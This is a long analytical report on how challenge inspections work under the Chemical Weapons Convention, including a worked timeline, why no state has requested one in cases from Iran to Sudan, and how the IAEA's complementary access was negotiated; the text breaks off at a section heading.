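The chemical talks put far more Western secrets at risk than the missile talks had. A state could make nerve agent in almost any industrial building, so a challenge could name almost any building, including a nuclear weapons laboratory or an intelligence station. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that the scope of challenge inspections was particularly difficult to agree on. He recalled that negotiators had originally thought of these inspections as dramatic measures of last resort, with a high political profile.

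Negotiators resolved the dispute through managed access, which let governments give up the right to refuse entry without exposing unrelated secrets. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief that attacks the treaty as a bad deal for America, blames Washington for dropping its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections. It says this concession and an American decision to give up chemical weapons even for retaliation put the talks "on the fast track". The brief is written to persuade senators, but Cooper's article does show that scope was still a problem at the end of 1990.

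The brief also dates the final draft to September 1991, about a year too early. That month, *Arms Control* (1991), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, still described a current draft based on the American proposal of 1984. The chairman's text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), is dated 10 August 1992. Its verification annex is more than twice as long as its articles, which suggests that much of the effort went into verification. States signed the Convention in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force in 1997.

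The United States and Britain voted in August 1991 to give UNSCOM unrestricted access to Iraq, at about the time Western governments were abandoning that standard for themselves. The two governments could defend the difference because Iraq had invaded a neighbor and used chemical weapons. But they understood what an inspected state would lose by granting unrestricted access.

In one respect the Convention goes further than the American draft, because it makes no exception for private owners. This removes the inequality that the Soviet commentary had complained about. Article IX, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets a member request an inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory or in any other place under that member's jurisdiction or control. The site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that "jurisdiction or control"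 also covers registered ships and aircraft, military bases abroad and occupied territory, so a member cannot escape a challenge by moving its weapons to a base in another country.

### A worked timeline

No state has yet requested a challenge inspection, so the timetable here comes from the text of Article IX and Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex. In this hypothetical case, State B has a factory that makes flame retardants and has never declared it. One hall contains a workshop that repairs military radar, and State A suspects that the factory is making nerve agent in another. State A sends its request to the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, and to its Director-General, who heads the inspectors and other staff. The inspectors travel as fast as the rules permit, and State B delays them for as long as the rules allow.

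| Time | Hours after the team lands | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 07:00 | −13 | State A submits its request |
| Monday 08:00 | −12 | The Director-General sends State B the request and the location |
| Monday 19:00 | −1 | The Council's time to stop the inspection runs out |
| Monday 20:00 | 0 | The team lands |
| Tuesday 08:00 | 12 | State B must start recording vehicles that leave the factory |
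| Tuesday 20:00 | 24 | State B must have accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| Wednesday 08:00 | 36 | The team must have reached the perimeter |
| Saturday 08:00 | 108 | State B must have let the team inside |
| Tuesday 20:00 | 192 | The 84 hours of inspection end |

State B has five days between learning which factory is under suspicion and having to let inspectors inside. The December 1987 draft had envisaged inspection within two days of a request.

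#### The request and the Council's vote

State A could begin by asking State B for an explanation, which State B would have to provide within ten days. It could also ask through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to pass the question on and can later have experts examine the matter. State A doesn't have to take either step before requesting a challenge inspection, and in this case asking first would let State B know which factory to clean up.

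State A can instead ask the Director-General discreetly whether inspectors are ready to leave at once. Its request must then identify the country and the point of entry, describe the size and type of the site, and explain which rule State B may be breaking and what information the suspicion is based on. State A can provide the exact location later, as long as the Director-General has time to pass it to State B 12 hours before the team lands. If inspectors needed two days to travel, State A could keep the factory's identity to itself for the first day and a half.

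The Council then has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope, and only if three-quarters of all its members vote to stop it. With 41 members, that takes 31 votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection go ahead. The requesting and inspected states may not take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them don't. If the inspection instead needed approval by the same majority, nine absent members could block it.

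The Council may go on discussing the case after that, but its deliberations cannot delay the inspectors.

#### The team and the observer

The Director-General chooses the team from a list of inspectors designated for challenge inspections and keeps it as small as the job permits. The team may not include citizens of State A or State B. Such a rule would have removed Iraq's complaint about Americans in UNSCOM teams, at least formally. However, it cannot stop an inspector of another nationality from working for a foreign intelligence service.

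State A can ask to send an observer, who may come from a third country. State B should normally accept. It may refuse, but the final report must record the refusal. The observer stays in contact with State A's embassy throughout the inspection and can make recommendations to the team. State B decides how much the observer sees inside the factory.

#### The dispute over the perimeter

State A marks a line around the factory on a map. The line must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. State B can object and propose a different line, but its line must enclose everything inside State A's, including the suspicious hall.

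State B can, however, keep inspectors further from the hall and delay them. The two sides have until 24 hours after the landing to agree at the point of entry. If they fail, State B must drive the team to its own proposed line within the next 12 hours, and negotiations continue there for up to 72 hours. If there is still no agreement, State B's line becomes final. State B gains only the delay, because Part X, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires it to provide access within the originally requested perimeter by 108 hours after the landing, whichever line became final.

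The inspectors may use location-finding equipment and check landmarks against their maps to make sure State B has not taken them to a different factory.

Most of these delays would disappear if State B had declared the factory. State B would then have to bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing. At a declared weapons site or a declared industrial plant covered by these rules, the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan may take no more than three hours. Inspectors could therefore be inside 27 hours after landing, a quarter of the time State B can take at an undeclared factory. Negotiators had some reason to allow more time at undeclared sites, because no one has agreed in advance on their boundaries or on what is secret there. But this means that a state that fails to declare a plant gets about three more days before inspectors enter.

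#### What can leave the factory

Twelve hours after the team lands, State B must start recording the vehicles that leave the factory. State B also gets 12 hours' notice before the landing, so nobody has to record what drives out for a full day after the notice. State A would have to watch the factory by satellite during that day. After that, State B may keep the record itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video, or let inspectors do it.

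The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter, on Wednesday morning at the latest. They photograph and log the traffic and may inspect departing vehicles, though here too State B can cover up unrelated secrets. Personal passenger cars and people leaving on foot are exempt from inspection. The team would probably catch a truckload of shells, but an employee could walk out with a folder of production records or a computer drive. Ekeus conceded that Iraq might have disposed of documents during a delay of about seventeen hours in 1996.

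The team can start gathering evidence on arrival, before Saturday, by taking wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. A larger perimeter moves this strip further from the suspicious hall, which gives State B a reason to propose one. Even so, five days is little time to remove every trace of nerve agent production from pipes, drains and soil, though it is probably plenty of time to remove finished munitions.

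### What State B may keep hidden

Under paragraph 38 of Part X, State B "shall provide access" within the perimeter, but it negotiates with the team over the "extent and nature" of access to any particular place inside. Resolution 707 did not allow Iraq to negotiate access in this way.

Before the inspectors enter, State B gives them a briefing and a map showing every structure on the site. It can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion, such as the radar workshop. The team writes a plan and shows it to State B, which can suggest changes at any stage. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and go further only as necessary. They may not seek information clearly unrelated to chemical weapons, or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

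Besides draping the radar sets, removing papers, logging off computers and letting the team see only a sample of rooms, State B can ask for several further limits:

- In exceptional cases, a single inspector enters a particular part of the site while the others wait outside.
- State B's own staff carry out some of the work, for instance by taking a sample at a point the inspectors choose.
- The laboratory tests samples only for whether they contain chemicals on the Convention's three lists, or products of their breakdown.

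Limiting tests to listed chemicals protects trade secrets, because a full analysis of a sample could reveal a company's recipe, but it can also miss illegal weapons. The Convention bans toxic chemicals by their purpose, so an agent made as a weapon is illegal even if it is on no list, according to the analysis on the US government's US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Members added the Novichok family of nerve agents to the most restrictive list only through changes that took effect in June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Before then, a test limited to listed chemicals could have missed an illegal Novichok agent.

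Paragraph 41 requires State B to allow "the greatest degree of access", but lets it take into account its constitutional duties on property rights and on searches and seizures. The clause suits the United States particularly well, because a treaty that covers private factories was bound to conflict with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. If the flame retardant company refused to open a laboratory and a court upheld the refusal, State B's government could admit the inspectors to the rest of the site but not to that laboratory. State B may also take any measures necessary to protect its national security.

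State B could use these exceptions to hide a weapons plant if the Convention did not attach duties to them. State B may not use either exception to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means, in addition to its duty to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion.

This is fairly easy at the radar workshop. Inspectors can look in from the door, see racks of electronics under sheets and no chemical piping, and take a wipe from the floor. It is harder at a closed laboratory, where State B might offer purchase records for chemicals, interviews with staff or a sample from the laboratory's drain. The Convention does not say how much of this is enough, and Part X gives no one the power to settle a disagreement between the team and State B. The inspectors can argue for access, but they cannot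 force entry.

The inspectors can still report what happened, and their final report must assess how much access and cooperation State B gave and how far this allowed them to do their job. If they found no nerve agent but could not enter the laboratory, they would have to report both facts. Each refusal of access therefore does State B some harm, especially if the alternatives it offered were unconvincing. How much harm depends on other governments, which may have political reasons to accept a poor explanation.

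Iraq had to bargain for its special procedures at sensitive sites, whereas State B would be using rights it had held since joining the Convention. This makes obstruction harder to identify, because State B may be acting lawfully when it covers a machine or keeps an inspector out of a room. In exchange, inspectors get fixed deadlines, where Resolution 707 required only "immediate" access. State B breaks the Convention if it has not let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's landing.

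### The report and the judgment

The 84 hours start when State B gives the team access and can be extended only if State B agrees. The team then leaves the country and has 72 hours from its return to submit a preliminary report, which goes to both states and the Executive Council. State B sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the team to withhold confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW decides whether to make the changes. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection and goes to every member of the Convention.

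Inspectors establish the facts, and the Executive Council judges whether State B broke the Convention, whether the request was within the Convention's scope and whether State A abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether State A should bear some of the cost. Both states may take part in this review. If State B is at fault, the Council can take measures itself or recommend action to the conference of all members.

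Under Article VIII, the Council decides questions of substance by two-thirds of all its members unless the Convention specifies another majority. Finding State B in violation would therefore take 28 votes, and an abstention would now help State B. A divided Council could not keep inspectors out of the factory, but it might be unable to agree that they had found a violation.

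## Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force in April 1997. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that states had never invoked the right, and no request has become public since. A secret request seems unlikely, because it would go to all 41 governments on the OPCW's Executive Council. On 23 November 2026, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the Council was considering accusations against Sudan. According to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Dallafior said that some states had asked for clarification under Article IX, a milder step than a challenge inspection.

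### Accusations that led to no request

The United States began accusing Iran soon after Iran ratified the Convention in 1997. NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview* notes that US intelligence agencies alleged until 2003 that Iran had a stockpile of chemical weapons, and that these assessments largely changed afterwards. In January 2002 a senior State Department official, John Bolton, told the Conference on Disarmament that a challenge inspection might sometimes be the best way to settle such concerns, but the United States never asked for one.

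American suspicion later moved from stockpiles to drugs such as fentanyl. The Trench's *Weaponisation of fentanyl* (2025) traces the change through the State Department's annual reports. In 2015 the department questioned Iran's work on potent pharmaceutical compounds, and by 2020 it suspected an offensive purpose. Israel repeated the charge at the OPCW's annual conference in 2024, but it is not a member of the Convention and so cannot request an inspection. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) advised Israel to consider joining, and said that more strikes on Iran's chemical weapons sites might be necessary. In April 2026, after Israel had struck suspected sites, Stricker (2026), of the same think tank, wrote that others "may still be untouched".

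Cuba alleged that the United States was violating the Convention at its Guantanamo Bay base. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists this among the unresolved disputes of the treaty's first five years. The right to request an inspection covers military bases abroad, so Cuba could have asked for one.

Britain had possible grounds for a challenge inspection in 2018, after someone used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. British officials hinted that Russia had kept part of its old weapons program undeclared. But as Trapp recounts, Britain treated the attack as a criminal case, asked OPCW experts to confirm which agent it was, and never formally pursued the suspected program at the OPCW.

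Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using toxic chemicals. According to *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, an opinion article by two arms-control specialists in The Jerusalem Post, the OPCW confirmed that Russia used riot-control agents against Ukrainian soldiers. Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*, reports that Russia was counting on a visit by OPCW experts in 2027. A government with samples and witnesses on its own side of the front can invite experts to examine them, so it does not need a right to enter the enemy's territory.

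Sudan is the most recent case and the one where a request would be easiest to justify. In April 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, and then imposed sanctions. Sudan denied the charge. Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that Sudan also complained that Washington had not taken the charge to the OPCW. Mauritania did so in June, when its *Note Verbale* (2025) asked the Executive Council to help clarify the reports. In October Human Rights Watch called on all members to support an investigation that would include a challenge inspection.

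No state has requested a challenge inspection. In July 2026 the US ambassador told the Council that Sudan should give the OPCW "unhindered, transparent access" (Flatoff, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, 2026). Sudan presented an interim report from its own national committee, which had found no evidence. The *Washington Post* then published an investigation, based on videos, documents and messages, that pointed to a secret program to make and test chlorine bombs. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that it looked on the surface like a chemical weapons program, and pointed out that the OPCW could act only on a mandate from its members (*Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry*, 2026). The OPCW told The National that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification. An accused state has ten days to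 answer such a request, but seventeen months after Mauritania's note the Council was still considering the matter.

### How members dealt with Syria instead

Syria had not joined the Convention in August 2013, when an attack with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a densely populated area near Damascus. Western governments threatened air strikes. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Convention.

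On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted the plan, with inspection terms that went well beyond those in the Convention. Inspectors were to visit, as soon as possible, any further site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian program, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted or consultations had resolved the matter. The Executive Council could not vote to stop such a visit. Immediately afterwards, the UN Security Council backed the decision with Resolution 2118, which made it binding under the UN Charter. Syria, like Iraq, had accepted inspectors under threat of attack, though it had not lost a war.

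A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations eliminated Syria's declared chemical weapons stockpile in about a year. No member ever used the special right to name other sites in Syria for inspection, even though no vote could block such a request. This counts against the view that the Convention's blocking vote discourages requests.

By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and growing doubts about Syria's declaration. In response, the director-general set up two bodies with Syria's agreement. A Fact-Finding Mission examined whether attacks had taken place, and a Declaration Assessment Team tried to fill the gaps in what Syria had declared. Trapp thinks that members avoided the Convention's formal procedures because they feared the political risks, and because a failed first attempt could have damaged the procedures. As a result, members had never negotiated terms of reference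 for either body. Both bodies depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and both governments could dispute the methods and the standard of proof.

The Council also ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a research center near Damascus, with unfettered access to every building. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reconstructs the first inspection from OPCW reports. On 19 January 2017 Syria learned that inspectors would arrive ten days later. Shortly before they were due to set out, it asked for a postponement on security grounds, and they did not get in until 25 February. Syria therefore had more than five weeks' warning, compared with about five days for a challenge inspection, and the team still did not see every area. Neither this inspection nor the next one, in November, found chemicals on the Convention's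 lists.

On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, including Barzah. Paul Walker, an arms-control specialist whom Greengarden interviewed, asked why governments that knew enough about these sites to bomb them had not requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden argued that they should have, and that they still could. The Pentagon thought Syria had probably kept some ability to carry out more chemical attacks.

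Syria had certainly kept some weapons. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, a cooperative government let inspectors look for what remained, and in May 2026 they confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first since 2014. Syria had hidden chemical weapons for more than a decade while every other member state had the right to request an inspection of any site in the country, but none did. An inspection might not have found the weapons, since the accuser has to name a site and may not have known the right one.

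### Trial inspections and the 2002 workshop

Several governments, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States, have rehearsed challenge inspections on their own territory. Britain held trials at government sites, mainly to learn how to protect national security and intelligence secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarized the lessons in a talk recorded in Tucker's volume. The main one was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", if the host limits the access and prepares the site carefully.

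The trials showed that a state can admit inspectors without losing its secrets. This weakens the case for an outright right of refusal, especially as the evidence comes from a government with nuclear weapons and much to hide. But the trials could not show that inspectors would catch a state that was cheating, because the hosts had no illegal weapons to conceal. The teams were also small, at around ten people.

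Some other lessons were about behavior. Hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. In one British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had a list of secrets to collect, so the hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused the hosts of hiding essential information.

In May 2002 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington for three days to work through a larger case. They included US and British defense officials, an OPCW inspector, a former UNSCOM inspector and Graham Cooper, who had been Britain's alternate representative to the OPCW until 1999. The participants only discussed a written scenario, stage by stage, from the points of view of the accuser, the accused, the inspectors and the press.

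In the scenario, the United States suspects a fictional country of making nerve agent at an undeclared chemical complex with about 50 buildings. Its evidence is a doctor's second-hand report, an intercepted telephone call and infrared images of unusual work at night. The OPCW wants to send 30 inspectors but cannot find enough airline seats, so they travel on four flights over two days. The host waits the full 108 hours that the Convention allows before letting them in. It then sends all the workers home, supposedly to make access easier, so the inspectors have almost nobody to interview and find some doors locked.

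At the research laboratory, the host lets the team see five of the 15 rooms, chosen at random by number, and all five are empty. On the way out, the team leader asks to see what looks like a high-security area, but the host replies that it was not among those chosen at random. The host also refuses samples from some waste drums and offers treated waste water instead. The inspectors find no listed nerve agents but leave with several doubts, and the host demands compensation from the United States.

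Each of the host's moves is at least arguably lawful. Some participants thought the team should have rejected the random draw, which suits a row of identical storage bunkers much better than a laboratory where every room may have a different purpose. Several suggested that the team should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before picking its five rooms.

The discussion also exposed problems that better tactics would not solve:

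- The OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections and no aircraft of its own.
- It employed few interpreters with technical vocabulary. In a trial in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but no Portuguese and understood about three-quarters of what they heard.
- A team could analyze perhaps five to seven samples on site in the 84 hours available.
- Software that protects trade secrets could reduce an analysis to a yes or no, so the chemist could not tell whether the machine was working properly.
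- The OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, and inspectors could examine hard disks only as far as their own skills allowed.

The participants nevertheless concluded that the first request was "long overdue". They thought one or two requests a year would be good for the treaty, but warned that a poorly founded request could do as much damage as making no request at all.

### What holds governments back

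Governments may fear exposing their intelligence sources. Under the Convention, an accuser need only state a "concern" and does not have to reveal its sources. But inspectors need fairly precise details to know where to look, and the workshop's participants expected anything discussed in the Executive Council to leak. This probably worried Washington in the Iranian case, since Iran had a seat on the Council in 2002. Fear of exposure explains much less about Syria in 2018, when the United States revealed which sites it suspected by bombing them. In Sudan, journalists have published much of the evidence, although the location of any remaining stocks may still be secret.

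Fear of finding nothing fits more of the cases. The accused state would certainly present a clean result as proof of innocence, even though it isn't. If the United States had challenged Iran over a stockpile in 2002, it would have staked its credibility on an assessment that its own agencies largely changed soon afterwards. At Barzah, two inspections had already found nothing, and a third clean result would have made the missile strikes harder to justify. The workshop's participants wanted accusers to lower expectations in advance and describe an inspection as a way to clarify a concern. They doubted that a violator would ever let inspectors into a building full of chemical weapons, because refusing would harm it less than being discovered.

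A violator could also remove the evidence before the inspectors enter. This risk is a weak reason not to challenge a suspected nerve agent plant, which would be hard to clean in time, but a stronger one when the suspected weapon is chlorine. Sudan could move a few dozen gas cylinders in an afternoon, and inspectors who found them would still have to show that they were not for water treatment.

Fear of a retaliatory request should affect the United States most, because it has so many secret sites. But the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The Convention contains no such exception, so a president who used this power to block a challenge inspection would break the treaty while complying with US law.

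The Act also protects private owners. If an owner refuses to admit a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. Tucker writes that a site with three unwilling owners needs three warrants, and that most other countries do not require a judge's warrant. The American rule fits poorly with the Convention because an American judge must see enough evidence to justify a search, but a foreign government can request an inspection based on a concern and withhold its best evidence.

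These provisions make retaliation less dangerous for Washington, though a refusal would be embarrassing and would encourage other states to refuse too. Fear of retaliation also cannot explain why other members have not requested inspections. Any member may challenge any other, and many have no weapons laboratories or intelligence stations to protect. Mauritania was willing to raise the accusations against Sudan in public, but chose to ask for clarification instead of an inspection.

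In most of the cases, states had easier options than a challenge inspection. Syria consented to missions, the evidence from Salisbury was on British soil, and governments concerned about Sudan could use the clarification procedure without forcing a confrontation. According to the workshop's participants, many countries would take a challenge without private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face". However, the accused state can prolong these alternatives. Their availability also does little to explain why the United States never requested an inspection of Iran and mostly repeated its accusations in annual reports.

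A shortage of money has recently become a further obstacle. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. The United States was therefore demanding OPCW access to Sudan while withholding money the OPCW would need to send anyone there. The shortage is too recent to explain why no state asked for a challenge inspection in earlier decades.

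The most convincing explanation is that an inspection might find no violation, and that the accuser can act without one. The United States imposed sanctions on Sudan based on its own determination under a 1991 American law, and it bombed Syrian sites without an OPCW finding against them. Once a government has publicly declared another guilty and begun to punish it, an inspection would add little and could contradict the accusation. Governments that are less sure of the facts would learn more from an inspection, but they are also less willing to make an accusation.

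### Does an unused right still deter?

In 2002 Bolton called challenge inspections a "deterrent to would-be violators", which they could be even if nobody had ever requested one. A government planning a secret weapons plant has to consider that any member could ask for an inspection, and that it would need 31 votes on the Council to stop it. Sudan would struggle to find those votes. In November 2026 it failed to keep its own seat on the Council for the term that begins in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Nobody can rule out that the right to request inspections has deterred some governments, because the record would not show plants they decided not to build.

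However, the prospect of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria, which kept undeclared weapons and went on carrying out chemical attacks for years after joining the Convention, and never faced a request. Other governments can see this and will judge the risk accordingly. Disuse also makes the first request harder to make. By 2002, only five years after the Convention took effect, the workshop's participants thought challenge inspections could no longer be described as a normal part of it. In the more than two decades since, every serious dispute has been handled by other means. The first government to request an inspection now would be making a much graver accusation than the treaty's negotiators intended.

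States still have the legal right to request a challenge inspection, so calling it a dead letter goes too far. Former inspectors and human rights groups keep naming it as an option, and a single government could use it by sending a request to The Hague. The right probably still helps deter violations at large, fixed plants, but does very little to deter anyone from keeping small stocks of an ordinary industrial chemical. Even at the plants, deterrence depends on violators believing that some government would request an inspection.

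## Nuclear safeguards: complementary access under the Additional Protocol

In the early 1990s the IAEA had the right to carry out special inspections of undeclared places but, like the OPCW later, hardly ever used it. After Iraq and North Korea exposed the limits of these inspections, the agency's members negotiated complementary access, which inspectors now use routinely. The negotiating record shows which powers the agency asked for and which governments cut them back.

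### Why the special inspection was not enough

The ordinary safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a broad task but limited means to carry it out. The agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, so the agency should check that the state's declaration is both correct (everything on it is accounted for) and complete (nothing is missing). In the first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) report that the agency concentrated on correctness and checked it well. They know of no significant diversion of declared material under such an agreement.

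These safeguards were weak at checking whether a state's declaration was complete. Inspectors could not enter the building next door to the one they were visiting, which is how Iraq hid much of its nuclear research. States did not have to report workshops that made parts for uranium centrifuges, because the workshops held no nuclear material. A state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could almost finish one in secret without breaking any rule. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that set its policy, dealt with this last gap in 1992 by asking states for plans as soon as they decide to build.

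In the same month the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections, but said they "should only occur on rare occasions". The agency had carried out just one, in Romania, at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities. If a state refused an inspection, the director general needed a compelling case to win the Board's support, and governments came to see the procedure as confrontational. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that even a tip about Iraq's Tarmiya plant before the Gulf War would have been enough to persuade the Board.

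North Korea tested the right in 1993. Its safeguards agreement had taken effect in April 1992, and the country had declared that it separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single run. Swabs from the plant's work cabinets indicated several runs. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures nearby that looked like disguised stores of radioactive waste. Samples of the waste could have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

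North Korea replied that the structures were military and had nothing to do with the plant. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea rejected it. The Board demanded access within three months. North Korea rejected that too and threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Board declared it in breach and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but could not make it do so. The United States eventually negotiated the Agreed Framework, which froze the plants under IAEA supervision.

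The agency had succeeded in detecting a false declaration with its ordinary powers, but its attempt at a special inspection did not get inspectors inside.

South Africa, by contrast, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, pressure to explain such places contributed to South Africa's decision in 1993 to disclose that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. South Africa had already given up its weapons, so it had much less to lose than North Korea. Still, inspectors learned a great deal by asking about one odd place after another, without a formal confrontation.

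### What the agency asked for

The IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, took some of its ideas from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1993 the director general's advisory group on safeguards recommended using the Convention's managed access rules for visits to suspected undeclared sites. Several governments were uneasy. Germany worried that the agency would look like an "international police force", and India feared "police on the prowl".

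Some proposals were dropped before the formal talks began, and none of them became duties in the final text. The secretariat had wanted to verify imports and exports of nuclear equipment, and to have states describe commercial, industrial and military premises near nuclear sites. The United States had pushed for reports on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

A committee open to all IAEA members worked on the secretariat's draft from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved the result unchanged on 15 May 1997. American pressure helped. Oliver Meier, in a paper cited by Rosenthal and colleagues, writes that it took a personal call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change Germany's position. Iraq, whose conduct had prompted the reform, had lost the war and had no influence over the talks.

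The model text, INFCIRC/540, first requires a much longer declaration from the state, covering its uranium mines, nuclear waste, every building on a nuclear site, much of its nuclear research, its manufacture and export of specialized equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. According to the IAEA, the main aim is to provide assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". Complementary access lets the agency visit locations in the state. The text reserves the word "inspection" for checks under the older agreement and does not use it for these visits.

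### Where inspectors may go, and for what reason

Article 4 allows access for three purposes, and Article 5 lists the places. The second volume of the same history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), explains how the two articles relate.

| Place | Reason the agency needs | Can the state offer something else? |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site, and other places declared to hold nuclear material or ore | None beyond assuring that nothing is undeclared | No |
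| Closed-down nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | No |
| Declared places without nuclear material, such as research laboratories and equipment makers | A question or inconsistency | Yes, if it is unable to give access |
| Any other place the agency names | A question or inconsistency | Yes, if it is unable to give access |

The secretariat's first drafts did not require inspectors to have a reason for most of these visits. Japan, Brazil, Egypt, Argentina, Belgium and Cuba wanted to allow access only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and Brazil wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". A state could then have contested every visit by arguing that the inconsistency was minor. Australia and Sweden were among the states that objected to these limits. The United States argued for largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites. It also warned that an agency without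 the means to investigate undeclared places would be "fighting the last war".

In October 1996 the committee's chairman proposed a compromise that distinguished places with nuclear material from places without it. Many delegations accepted it, probably because governments already regulated the first group closely, while most of the second group were private businesses. The distinction suited governments better than inspectors, because a state with a secret enrichment plant would be very unlikely to declare the nuclear material there.

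Article 4 also bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" seeking to verify the declaration. Many governments thought inspectors carried out ordinary safeguards by rote, without asking whether each check was useful, and did not want this extended to many more places. Nobody defined either word, and some delegates could not tell them apart. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that inspectors should not treat these visits like nuclear accounting, in which they check every balance of material to a statistical standard.

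The ban limits how much the agency can check, but the agency still chooses where. Germany suggested choosing places by random sampling, but the committee did not adopt this, which helped the inspectors because random selection would not let them follow up a suspicion. The secretariat also decides whether a question exists, and it can rely on any information it has, including press reports and other governments' intelligence. South Korea proposed a narrower rule for taking samples outside declared nuclear sites, under which only a state's own declaration and earlier visits could justify a request, but no other delegation supported it.

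When a question arises, the agency normally lets the state explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Many discrepancies can therefore be resolved in writing, without a visit.

### Two hours or a day

Inspectors must generally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site for other work, they can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Each notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and the activities planned.

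The secretariat had asked for no notice on sites where inspectors were already working. It said it would be unreasonable to make an inspector in a control room wait 24 hours to find out what is behind a door. Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany nevertheless proposed 24 hours for every location. Algeria wanted 36 hours, Egypt and Syria wanted 48, and in January 1997 Syria and Saudi Arabia spoke of 48 or even 72. Some of these proposals would have weakened ordinary safeguards, which already allowed a share of routine inspections without notice.

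The demands for notice reflected a practical problem, since the officials escorting inspectors might have no right to enter a neighboring building themselves. But in field trials the secretariat had run, inspectors reached the place they asked to see within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The governments concerned cooperated in the trials, so the results show that quick access is practical, not that a government with something to hide would grant it.

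Germany then proposed the two-hour rule that became the basis of the final text. Japan wanted the exception for even shorter notice to cover cases such as "hot pursuit". The secretariat thought the phrase too dramatic and wanted the exception to also cover cases where an inspector simply sees something puzzling. The text does not define "exceptional circumstances", and the agency alone decides when they exist.

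Even with 24 hours' notice, complementary access is much quicker than a challenge inspection, which can leave five days between the notice and entry to an undeclared factory. States with an Additional Protocol also agree to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so a government has less chance to delay a visit with paperwork.

### What inspectors may do inside

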